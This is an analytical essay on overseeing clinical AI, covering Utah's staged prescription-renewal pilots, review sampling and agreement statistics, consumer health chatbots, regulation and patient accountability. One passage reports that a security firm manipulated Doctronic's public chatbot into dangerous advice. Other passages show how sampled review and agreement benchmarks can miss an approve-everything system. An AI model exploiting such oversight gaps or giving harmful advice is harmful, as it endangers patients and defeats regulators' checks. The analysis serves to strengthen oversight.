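A doctor who checks every prescription renewal has less time for her patients, and most of the renewals will be fine. Staged authorisation is meant to save some of that time by reducing review as evidence of safety builds up. Utah has gone further with this than most places, through agreements with companies whose software renews prescriptions or plans treatment.

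### Utah's pilots

Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend a rule for one company while the company tests one product, if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. A first test can last up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, according to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*.

The company Doctronic signed an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025 and started its pilot in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's software renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The patient proves her identity and photographs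 her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health problems. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

Legion Health's software does the same for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. It must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

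Nolla Health's acne app can also start a treatment from a restricted list of skin medicines, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the state office, calls acne common and comparatively low-risk.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
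|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews nearly 200 common medicines | Renews psychiatric medicines | Starts and renews acne treatments for the skin |
| Phase 1: review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | A physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients (since changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group) | A physician reviews the first 250 requests | Two physicians review every prescription |
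| Phase 2: review afterwards | Physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review the next 1,000 requests | Physicians review every case |
| Phase 3: review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% of cases each month |
| What permits the next phase | The state's approval. The original agreement tracks how often physicians agree with the software but sets no minimum | More than 98% agreement in phase 1 and more than 99% in phase 2 | At least 95% agreement (concordance) and no missed "hard stops" |

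A hard stop is a condition that should always block the prescription or send the patient to a physician. Nolla's hard stops include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a pilot has a critical failure or a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to full physician review.

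The state announced two other pilots alongside Nolla's in October 2026. August AI will renew medicines for long-term conditions, starting with about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will use a questionnaire to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review at first. Both companies must meet performance benchmarks before the state allows lighter review. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

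Doctronic's first phase improved when it changed to give regulators 250 cases for each drug group instead of 250 in total. If 250 prescriptions cover nearly 200 medicines, physicians see on average little more than one of each, and a good record with allergy tablets is no evidence about blood thinners, which were also on Doctronic's original list. Even with separate counts, a rarely used medicine may contribute only one or two cases. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

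### Objections and early results

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended in a letter that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They warned that AI would authorise prescription renewals without adequate clinical oversight. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the board also said the state should have consulted it, and that the state declined to end the pilot. A physician was still reviewing every decision at the time, so the warning about oversight applied mainly to the later phases. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

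Mindgard, an AI security company, reported in 2026 that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous advice. The renewal pilot has tighter limits than the public chatbot, but physicians who check ordinary renewals learn little about how the software would respond to someone trying to trick it. Finding that out requires separate testing by people who deliberately attack the system.

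Utah has published much more about its benchmarks than its results. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no agreement rate, error rate or count of harmed patients for any pilot. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the office must report its findings to the legislature before 30 November each year.

### What a clean record can prove

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%. When a share *p* of renewals contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest error rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding none is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. That rate is 1.2% for 250 renewals and 0.24% for 1,250.

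This assumes that physicians notice every error. If they notice half, both limits double. A service that issued 10,000 renewals a year with a 1.2% rate of serious errors would make 120 of them a year. A clean first phase is therefore a reason to continue a pilot, but it is weak evidence that the software is safe.

The benchmark of no missed hard stops has the same limitation, with *n* being the number of patients who had a hard stop. If only 20 of Nolla's first 300 patients were pregnant, under 18 or otherwise unsuitable, the app could catch all 20 and still have a true miss rate as high as 14%.

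Sampling is even less likely to reveal rare errors. Suppose 10,000 prescriptions contain 10 serious errors and physicians read a random 10%. Each error has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the sample contains none of them about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). Reviewers who notice half of the errors in the prescriptions they read will miss all ten about 60% of the time. With a 5% sample, the minimum in Doctronic's final phase, the same reviewers will miss all ten about 78% of the time.

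Random samples are better at detecting a system that has become much worse. If there were 100 serious errors instead of 10, reviewers checking a 10% sample would find about five, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%. But the prescriptions would already have gone to the pharmacy, so finding the errors would mostly help later patients.

Physicians could find more errors without reading more cases by focusing on risky prescriptions. Suppose eight of the ten errors are among 1,000 prescriptions easily recognised as risky, such as blood thinners for people who take many other drugs. Physicians who read those 1,000 instead of a random 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of missing all eight, even if they noticed only half of the errors they saw. They would still need to read a small random sample, because the company could be wrong about which prescriptions are risky. August AI's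 pilot already sorts its medicines by risk, which would make this sampling easier.

### Why agreement isn't the same as being right

High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every request deserves approval. Suppose a physician would correctly refuse four of 250 requests. Software that approved everything would match her decisions on the other 246, or 98.4%, and would pass Legion's first benchmark despite wrongly approving those four. Doctronic's monthly reports must give separate agreement rates for approvals and denials, but software that never refuses has no denials to compare. A more useful figure would be the share of requests refused by the physician that the software also refused, which is zero in this example.

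A physician may also agree because she has already seen the software's recommendation. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect this. Companies could have physicians decide some cases before seeing the recommendation, and then compare their decisions with the software's recommendations.

Sometimes the physician and the software will lack the same fact. Suppose a patient forgets to mention that her last blood test showed failing kidneys. The software approves her renewal, and a physician who reads only her answers agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record, and weighed the advantages of access against the information that US clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the software is worse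 than current practice, but it doesn't make agreement between two uninformed reviewers good evidence that the renewal was safe.

Software can be right when it disagrees with a clinician, so a strict agreement target could penalise it for correct answers. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by its chief executive. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the software's performance better in 36.1% of them. Treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, so the agreement rate depends heavily on what counts as agreement. The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions.

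Patients' health would be a better measure. Doctronic has to report harm from a renewal only if it learns of the harm, and a patient who goes to a hospital may never tell the company. Utah could check hospital visits in the 90 days after each renewal and compare patients who used the software with similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. Randomly assigning willing patients to the software or a doctor would make the comparison stronger, but serious harm is rare, so the study would need many thousands of people.

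### What an update changes

All of this evidence comes from a particular version of the software. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates to its clinical guidelines and plans to use patients' outcomes in training, but it bases its review phases on the number of patients, not the software version. A company could therefore qualify for lighter review with one model and then switch to another. Utah's list of events that return a pilot to full review includes critical failures, data breaches and severe adverse events, but not updates.

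Repeating every phase after every small change would be impractical and would discourage companies from fixing known faults. A company could instead run its old cases through the new version and ask physicians to judge only the decisions that changed. This would miss some new errors, because the new version might ask patients questions whose answers aren't in the old records. After a major update, physicians should probably go back to approving renewals before they reach the pharmacy, at least for the riskier drugs.

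### Should software be licensed like a clinician?

The UK's National Commission compares its staged authorisation to "L-plates", the signs that learner drivers display. Bakul Patel, a former head of digital health at the FDA, and David Blumenthal, a former US national coordinator for health information technology, make a related proposal to oversee clinical AI the way clinicians are overseen, through training, examination and supervision.

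Hospitals can't list in advance every decision a new doctor will make, so they give her more freedom as senior colleagues see more of her work, rather than waiting for proof that she makes no mistakes. This gradual approach suits open-ended software better than a single approval does, and it gives a company a reason to collect evidence after launch.

The comparison between an LLM and a junior doctor fails in several places. A doctor who passes an exam on heart failure can probably also handle related problems that the exam left out, but an LLM's good performance on one task is weaker evidence that it will do well on the next. A company can also replace a model between one patient and the next, while a doctor remains the same person. And a junior doctor's dangerous habit affects only her own patients, whereas the same fault in a statewide service can affect everyone taking the same combination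 of drugs.

The doctor can also lose their licence, but software has none, so any penalty has to fall on the company or on a person. Utah's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched". But under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division won't enforce certain conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The patient can still sue if the renewal harms her, but for licensing purposes that physician's responsibility is close to nominal.

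The L-plate comparison also fits the second phase of these pilots poorly. A driving instructor sits in the car and can tell the learner to brake, but the physician in this phase is more like an instructor who watches a recording of the drive afterwards.

Software also has some advantages over a trainee. A company can test it on thousands of rare emergencies before using it with patients, while a junior doctor may go years without seeing one. Doctronic's agreement requires a record of every decision point, which no hospital could ask of a doctor. A licensing scheme that copied medical training too closely would waste these advantages.

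### The case for less review

Requiring a clinician to approve everything can leave people with no care where there are few clinicians. A 2026 article in The Lancet makes this argument and calls constant human availability unrealistic in such places. In Utah, all but five counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's application. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, one of the state's largest health systems, said at the announcement of the October pilots that up to 40% of the people who provide care today will have retired by 2035, KPCW reports.

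A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while she waits for a doctor is also at risk, and a count of the software's errors wouldn't include her. Doctronic says in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient, so software that asks every patient about side effects and other medicines could be more thorough.

Reviewing only a sample can save a lot of time. At three minutes each, reviewing 10,000 renewals takes 500 hours, while reviewing 10% of them takes 50. If there are 10 serious errors and physicians notice half, reviewing every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy would prevent about five of them. The 450 hours saved by sampling would be enough for 1,350 appointments of 20 minutes, or 270 for each serious error prevented by full review. In a county with no psychiatrist, those appointments might well prevent more harm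 than the reviews would. Review also becomes harder to justify as the software's error rate falls, because reviewers can wrongly change correct outputs.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a supervised trial lets the state see which steps protect patients and which only cause delay. That is a good reason to run one, but the state will learn this only if physicians record what they corrected in the first phase and why. Without those records, if physicians stop reviewing and nobody reports a disaster, the state will find it hard to tell whether the review was useless or the harm went unnoticed.

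The people most affected by a shortage may not benefit. A source quoted by Drug Topics (2026) warns that the Doctronic service might not work for patients without internet access or confidence with technology. Many patients also learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and it may then contact their usual doctor anyway.

### The case for keeping a person on every decision

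Many people want a person to make clinical decisions, and reviewing only a monthly sample leaves most patients without one. Utah's pilots partly address this by letting patients ask for a physician at any time. But patients have to suspect a problem before they ask, and they often can't see the errors that review is meant to catch. For example, someone with early signs of a drug reaction may answer every question honestly and think the prescription renewal went well.

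The scarcity argument also doesn't justify everything the agreements allow. It is strongest for people who would otherwise go without care, but Doctronic can serve any eligible Utah resident, including one with a good doctor nearby. The state could limit lighter review to places with a shortage, but rural patients would then bear most of the risk of testing it. Anyone who defends that arrangement has to show that those patients want it, not just that they have few alternatives.

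Someone also has to decide how much disagreement to accept, and that is a judgement about which risks are worth taking. Nolla's benchmark allows up to 5%, while Legion's first one allows less than 2%. The difference may be sensible, since a poor choice of acne cream usually does less harm than a poor decision about an antidepressant. Companies can propose benchmarks, but the state office and the agency that regulates the field must approve them, with advice from clinical reviewers. The state's published review steps don't give patients a role in that decision.

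Reducing review may also be hard to reverse. Suppose a company handles 10,000 renewals a month and keeps enough physicians to review 10% of them, which takes 50 hours a month. After a serious failure, it would need 500 hours a month, or about three full-time physicians. If it couldn't find them, it would have to stop renewing prescriptions for patients who depend on it, and their previous doctors might no longer have room for them. Before allowing the final phase, a state could require the company to name the physicians who would take over and show that they could start within a day.

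## Who oversees health chatbots that people use without a clinician?

In the first phase of Utah's pilots, a physician reads every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. No clinician has to read ChatGPT's answer when someone asks whether chest tightness can wait until Monday, either before or after the person acts on it.

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to its developer, OpenAI. The company's count for January 2026 was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, which found that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

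Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's findings that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and that people in underserved rural areas of the US send it nearly 600,000 health messages a week.

In the King's College London poll of UK adults, 10% had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support instead of seeing a trained person. Among those who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had decided against seeking professional care because of a chatbot's response, according to King's Health Partners. Some of them were probably right not to seek care, but the poll can't show how many should have.

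### What the companies offer and check

OpenAI tested a dedicated health service with a limited group from January 2026 and began opening it to US adults in July. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can connect Apple Health, medical records from supported US hospital systems, and accounts with the health companies One Medical and Function Health. ChatGPT can then compare a new blood test with the last one. The early version had a separate space for health conversations, but over 70% of its users' health conversations happened elsewhere in ChatGPT. The current version can therefore use the connected data in any conversation, such as one about where to eat with a food allergy.

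Most of the checks OpenAI describes take place before release. Physicians write the test scenarios and scoring rubrics, and they tried the product with connected records. OpenAI also runs exercises in which testers try to get past the safeguards on sharing health data. Its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, states that the service isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment and tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help. Neither the help page nor OpenAI's account of its checks describes a clinician who reads live conversations or takes over in an emergency.

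A company can also loosen its own safeguards. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before using connected health data. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for add-ons, which allows "low-risk actions" by default. Many users will apparently no longer see a request each time.

*Emerging shadow health systems* lists similar moves by Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's Fitbit. According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both say people shouldn't use their chatbots to diagnose conditions or replace professional care. Both also say they don't train models on users' health data. But HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, doesn't bind either company, so a record loses that legal protection when a patient copies it from her hospital to a chatbot.

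### The user as reviewer

When someone uses a health chatbot without a clinician, the user is the only person who checks the answer before it takes effect. Users often have three of the four conditions for effective review: time to read the answer, authority to reject it, and the ability to do something else instead. They usually lack the fourth, knowledge of medicine and of how the system fails.

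The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the university's randomised trial, led by Andrew Bean, of how well people manage when using health chatbots without a clinician. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Nearly 1,300 participants in the UK had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used one of three LLMs: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any other method, and most used a search engine.

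When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. People using the same models identified it less than 35% of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Chatbot users were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

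Small differences in wording could change the advice people received. Two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model correctly told them to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

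In the trial, participants often didn't know which details to give, and the models mixed good advice with bad. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. But using the models better wouldn't have solved everything, because they gave the right next step in only about 56% of cases even when given the whole scenario. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms differently.

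People may not notice when a chatbot has given them poor help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with one that guides patients through preparing for an appointment. The 802 US participants and the clinicians who reviewed the conversations both preferred the guided version overall, but their ratings of individual conversations weren't significantly correlated.

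### Do newer studies agree?

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced several times. The later studies below test parts of the trial's explanation, but none repeats its main comparison by giving the same medical questions to people with a current chatbot and people without one.

The best support for that explanation comes from a Google study. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, for example by asking when the symptom started and what made it worse, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher. An answer counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a clinician. This result fits the Oxford finding that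 people leave out what the model needs. But the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers could measure accuracy only for users who reported a diagnosis.

Tests with scripted emergencies give mixed results. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies in a set of ten cases, while the NHS's online symptom checker missed one. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the measured failure comes from how researchers set up such tests. Tests with real users are still needed, because people may not mention the decisive symptom.

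Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. They found 15,555 conversations about health and had a Google model score the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. The median score was 6, but between 21% and 26% of conversations in each country contained an answer rated 3 or below, which the researchers called high-risk. For questions about managing a condition, the share was 40% to 48%.

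The judge then rescored 5,657 of the conversations using a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier ones. About a quarter of those it had rated safer were now rated high-risk. For example, advice to fast may not harm a healthy adult but could injure someone who mentioned an ulcer last month. Conversations about fitness had looked among the safest but were now among the riskiest.

In this sample, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria. The data end in February 2026, before OpenAI released its current models.

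These scores measure risk as judged by an LLM, not actual injuries. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, most often wrong or harmful advice (61) or a failure to refer the user to a professional (56). This gives the scores some support, but as with the audit of scribe notes, people who check flagged cases may tend to agree with the flags. The participants were paid crowdworkers, so the rates don't represent whole countries.

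A chatbot can still influence patients who go on to see a doctor. In the Sichuan experiment, patients offered the chatbot before their appointment reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, although some of these survey estimates were imprecise. Their doctors, however, found them easier to talk to. Chen and colleagues followed the patients for some months and found that those offered the chatbot were still having slightly more tests. There was no sign of worse health in the short term.

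### Why harm is hard to see

A 60-year-old man read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain, and they never saw the conversation.

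DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, use the case to argue that chatbot harm is hidden by the way these services work. Their argument has three steps:

1. The conversation stays with the company, so a doctor or regulator can't examine it.
2. A fluent, confident answer gives the user no sign that anything is wrong, so she doesn't complain. Someone wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may never connect a late diagnosis with the chat.
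3. Even if she does suspect the chatbot, no public system collects such reports, so nobody can see a pattern across patients.

Medicines are different, because doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect, and a regulator can notice when the same one keeps appearing.

The bromide case also shows how weak the evidence from a single case can be. The doctors diagnosed the poisoning, but wrote that they could never know with certainty what the man had read. ChatGPT might have told him to eat bromide, or he might have misread an answer about some other use of it, and these possibilities would call for different remedies.

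DeVerna and colleagues overstate the first step. ChatGPT lets users export their whole history, which is how Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained their data. The Sichuan researchers linked a chatbot's logs to hospital records. So outsiders can study these conversations if users or a health service cooperate. But a patient who is hallucinating can't easily export anything, and a regulator won't learn about a fault that appeared last week from a study of volunteers.

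Counts of known cases of harm are poor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and accounts that merged several events, it found one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so these low counts probably reflect what reaches the public record more than how often harm occurs.

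*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 of the accounts collected by a survey that invited people to report harm to their mental health. About half came from relatives, friends or partners. Many described delusions that the chatbot had seemed to confirm. Nobody verified the reports, and people who had come to no harm had no reason to reply, so the accounts can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

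Benefits are hard to see for the same reason. If a chatbot persuades a man with a brain bleed to call an ambulance, his hospital record will probably show only that he arrived. A reporting system that collected only injuries would therefore give regulators a biased view of the chatbot's effects.

### What courts and governments have done

Several families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, after relatives took their own lives following long conversations with chatbots. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) reports that the lawsuits accuse the chatbots of encouraging isolation from real relationships. In January 2026, Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. Pennsylvania has filed its own complaint against Character Technologies. A complaint contains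 accusations that have yet to be proven, and a settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the accusations are true, so neither establishes that a chatbot caused a death.

Some states have acted without waiting for the courts. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and Nevada restricted AI therapy the same year. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that the visible risks justify legislation even though the science is still developing, partly because companies haven't shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming that their chatbots are safe.

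California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, targets false credentials. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, developers may not use words or design features that imply a licensed professional is providing the care, and licensing boards can investigate and penalise violations. (AB 1979, the state's later law on clinical decisions, deals with work reserved for licensed professionals.)

A ban on posing as a doctor doesn't make a chatbot say that it isn't one. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) collected 855 responses to mental health questions from each of a range of models. These are the results for one recent model from each of four developers:

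| Model | Advised consulting a professional | Said it was not a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.7% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 92.3% | 28.5% |

The differences seem to reflect each developer's style more than the questions. Advice to consult a professional is probably more useful than a statement that ChatGPT isn't a doctor, since most users know that. The advice is less useful to someone who has already tried and failed to get an appointment.

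As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, according to *A pragmatic classification framework*. The exemption from device rules for software that advises health professionals doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* notes that device rules may apply when a company intends its chatbot to diagnose or treat, and that the thresholds vary between countries. A company that markets a therapy chatbot is therefore more likely to be regulated, while one that offers a general chatbot "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" may avoid regulation, even if people use both for the same purpose.

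### Weighing the remedies

Any restriction also affects people who have no clinician to turn to. For them, a chatbot is fairly compared with a search engine, a relative's advice or no help at all. The Oxford trial found that 2024 models had no advantage over a search engine, but a newer chatbot that asks good questions might do better.

Bans, the bluntest remedy, can remove untrustworthy products that claim to offer therapy. The American Psychological Association has warned people not to rely on chatbots for psychological treatment. But *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of LLM users had used LLMs for mental health, and many of those people will have used general chatbots. If a state bans only specialised services, someone waiting six months for a therapist can still use ChatGPT, which wasn't designed for therapy.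 A ban on specific conduct, such as claiming to be licensed or encouraging self-harm, would apply to both kinds of product while keeping some chatbots available to that person.

*Passing crises to a person* would help most in the cases people fear most, but rare emergencies are hard to pick out. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot in a week and 30,000 of them are in immediate danger. A detector that catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would pass on 27,000 real crises and about 300,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, the company would need around 1,560 staff working 35 hours a week, which a large company could afford. The greater harm may be to privacy, because strangers would read 300,000 conversations from people who weren't in danger, and some users might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if they expected a call. The company could reduce this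 harm by offering to connect users to a crisis line and letting them choose, except where the danger is immediate.

*Incident reporting* is cheaper and less intrusive. A chatbot could include a button that sends a public agency the user's description of what happened, along with the conversation if she agrees. People who don't suspect the chatbot wouldn't use the button, so clinicians would need to report cases too. Hospitals could start by asking patients on admission whether they had followed advice from an AI, which might have saved the bromide patient's doctors several days. Such reports can reveal a new kind of harm, but its rate can't be calculated from them unless companies also publish how many people ask about the subject.

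*Access to one's own transcripts* intrudes least on privacy, since the patient decides who sees them. DeVerna and colleagues want this access to be a right, so that it doesn't depend on each company's export feature. With the transcript, a doctor could correct the chatbot's actual advice instead of guessing at it. Someone would still have to decide whether to release the transcripts when the patient is unconscious or has died, because relatives may want to know what the chatbot said and the patient may have wanted it kept private.

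The most obvious missing remedy is outside audit, which can reveal patterns that no single user would notice. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports that systematic reviews consistently identify the lack of assessment after release as a critical gap. Auditors could use donated chat histories, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella protected their donors by removing names and other personal details on the donor's own computer before upload. Donors are unlikely to be typical users, though. Direct access to a company's records would give auditors a fairer sample, but they would be reading the conversations of people who never agreed to it. As a compromise, auditors could run their tests inside the company's systems and take away only totals. Even a legal right of access may not secure this. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give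 researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short.

Privacy and safety conflict most directly over memory. A chatbot can remember a user's ulcer and warn her against fasting only if the company keeps a record of it. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that about 30 data brokers on California's register report selling data to generative AI companies, so people have reason to worry about how their health details might be combined with other data about them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that expire, stay on the user's device or remain under her control.

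DeVerna and colleagues also propose that chatbots answer health questions only from sources vetted by professional medical societies, and that malpractice liability extend to chatbots that give medical guidance. Vetted sources would help with outdated or invented facts, but not with the main problem in the Oxford trial, where the models could usually identify the condition but users didn't get that answer from them. Liability would give companies a reason to fix that problem, though it could also make their chatbots' advice more defensive. Requiring a chatbot to ask about warning signs before it reassures anyone would address the problem more directly. For a "terrible headache", that could be a single question about whether it came on suddenly.

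## How can a community hold a deployed system to account?

Patients of the hypothetical clinic should find it easier than ChatGPT's users to get a harmful system changed, because the clinic chose its chatbot and can switch it off. How much influence they have depends on the role the clinic gives them.

Suppose residents think the chatbot tells too many people to stay at home. If the clinic only asks for their views, it can listen and change nothing. If a resident sits on the committee that runs the chatbot, she can see the figures and argue for a change, but the other members can outvote her. If the clinic's rules let a residents' panel suspend the chatbot, the clinic has to fix the problem or persuade the panel. So far, health services and regulators have mostly asked for views.

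### A seat on the committee

Some hospitals put patients on the committee that approves and withdraws AI tools. There is little evidence that these seats change decisions, and a single vote rarely changes the outcome. Suppose ten staff and one patient vote on a tool, and each staff member independently has an 80% chance of favouring it. The patient's vote decides the outcome only if the staff split five to five, which happens in fewer than 3% of decisions. The patient would have more influence if she could add items to the agenda, read incident reports before the meeting and require a written answer whenever the committee overrules her.

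In *Generative artificial intelligence in health technology assessment*, Pearce and Silva (2026) discuss a similar problem in the agencies that advise on which treatments a health system should pay for. They wrote on behalf of a patient and citizen group within HTAi, the field's international society, after an HTAi policy forum endorsed keeping a "human in the loop". They reply that it matters which humans are in the loop, because they are usually analysts and committee members, who may not notice when an AI system changes the meaning of what patients said.

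One of Pearce and Silva's examples is an LLM that summarises patients' written submissions. An agency might class this as low-risk because it is an office task. But if the summary turns "I was too tired to pick up my daughter" into "fatigue", the committee may give the patient's experience less weight, and an analyst checking for factual errors would find none. Pearce and Silva therefore want patients to help define which uses are risky before a tool is in routine use. They also think generative AI could help agencies take in far more patient testimony. Their article is an argument, not a study, so it doesn't show that agencies with patient members make better decisions.

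### Notice and opt-out

Patients can't object to a system they don't know about. California's AB 3030 requires notice of AI-written clinical messages, but only when no licensed provider has reviewed them.

Telling patients about AI can also affect their care. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes a University of Edinburgh study which found that patients might disclose less about sensitive matters, such as past substance abuse, if they knew AI was processing the consultation. This seems a better reason for doctors to offer to turn an AI scribe off than to avoid mentioning it, since patients who would have held something back if they had known about the scribe haven't really agreed to it.

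Patients may also want to opt out of having their records used to train AI. IrishHealthPro reports that an Irish citizens' jury supported using people's health data this way by default, as long as they were clearly informed and could opt out. This favours developers because many people never change a default, so the quality of the notice is very important.

An opt-out changes one patient's care but not the system. If 40 of the clinic's 1,000 chatbot users ask for a nurse instead, the chatbot stays the same for the other 960. If the wait for the nurse is three days, few people will opt out, even if they dislike the chatbot. Opt-outs could lead to changes in the system if the clinic agreed in advance to review the chatbot when, say, more than 5% of users opt out in a month.

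### Incident reports and public records

In the UK, patients and staff can report suspected side effects and faulty medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. The scheme already covers AI-enabled devices, but many clinicians don't know this, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a legal commentary on the UK Commission's call for evidence. Patients seem even less likely to know.

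Reporting also depends on patients knowing that AI was used in their care. Suppose an AI tool harms 100 patients in a year, one in five of them knows this, and one in ten of those who know sends a report. The regulator receives two reports. If every patient had known that AI was involved, it would have received ten, which is still few but enough to show a pattern. HSSIB, the safety investigator, wants patients to have easy ways to raise concerns and so influence how AI is governed. Their reports can have that influence only if somebody is obliged to respond to them.

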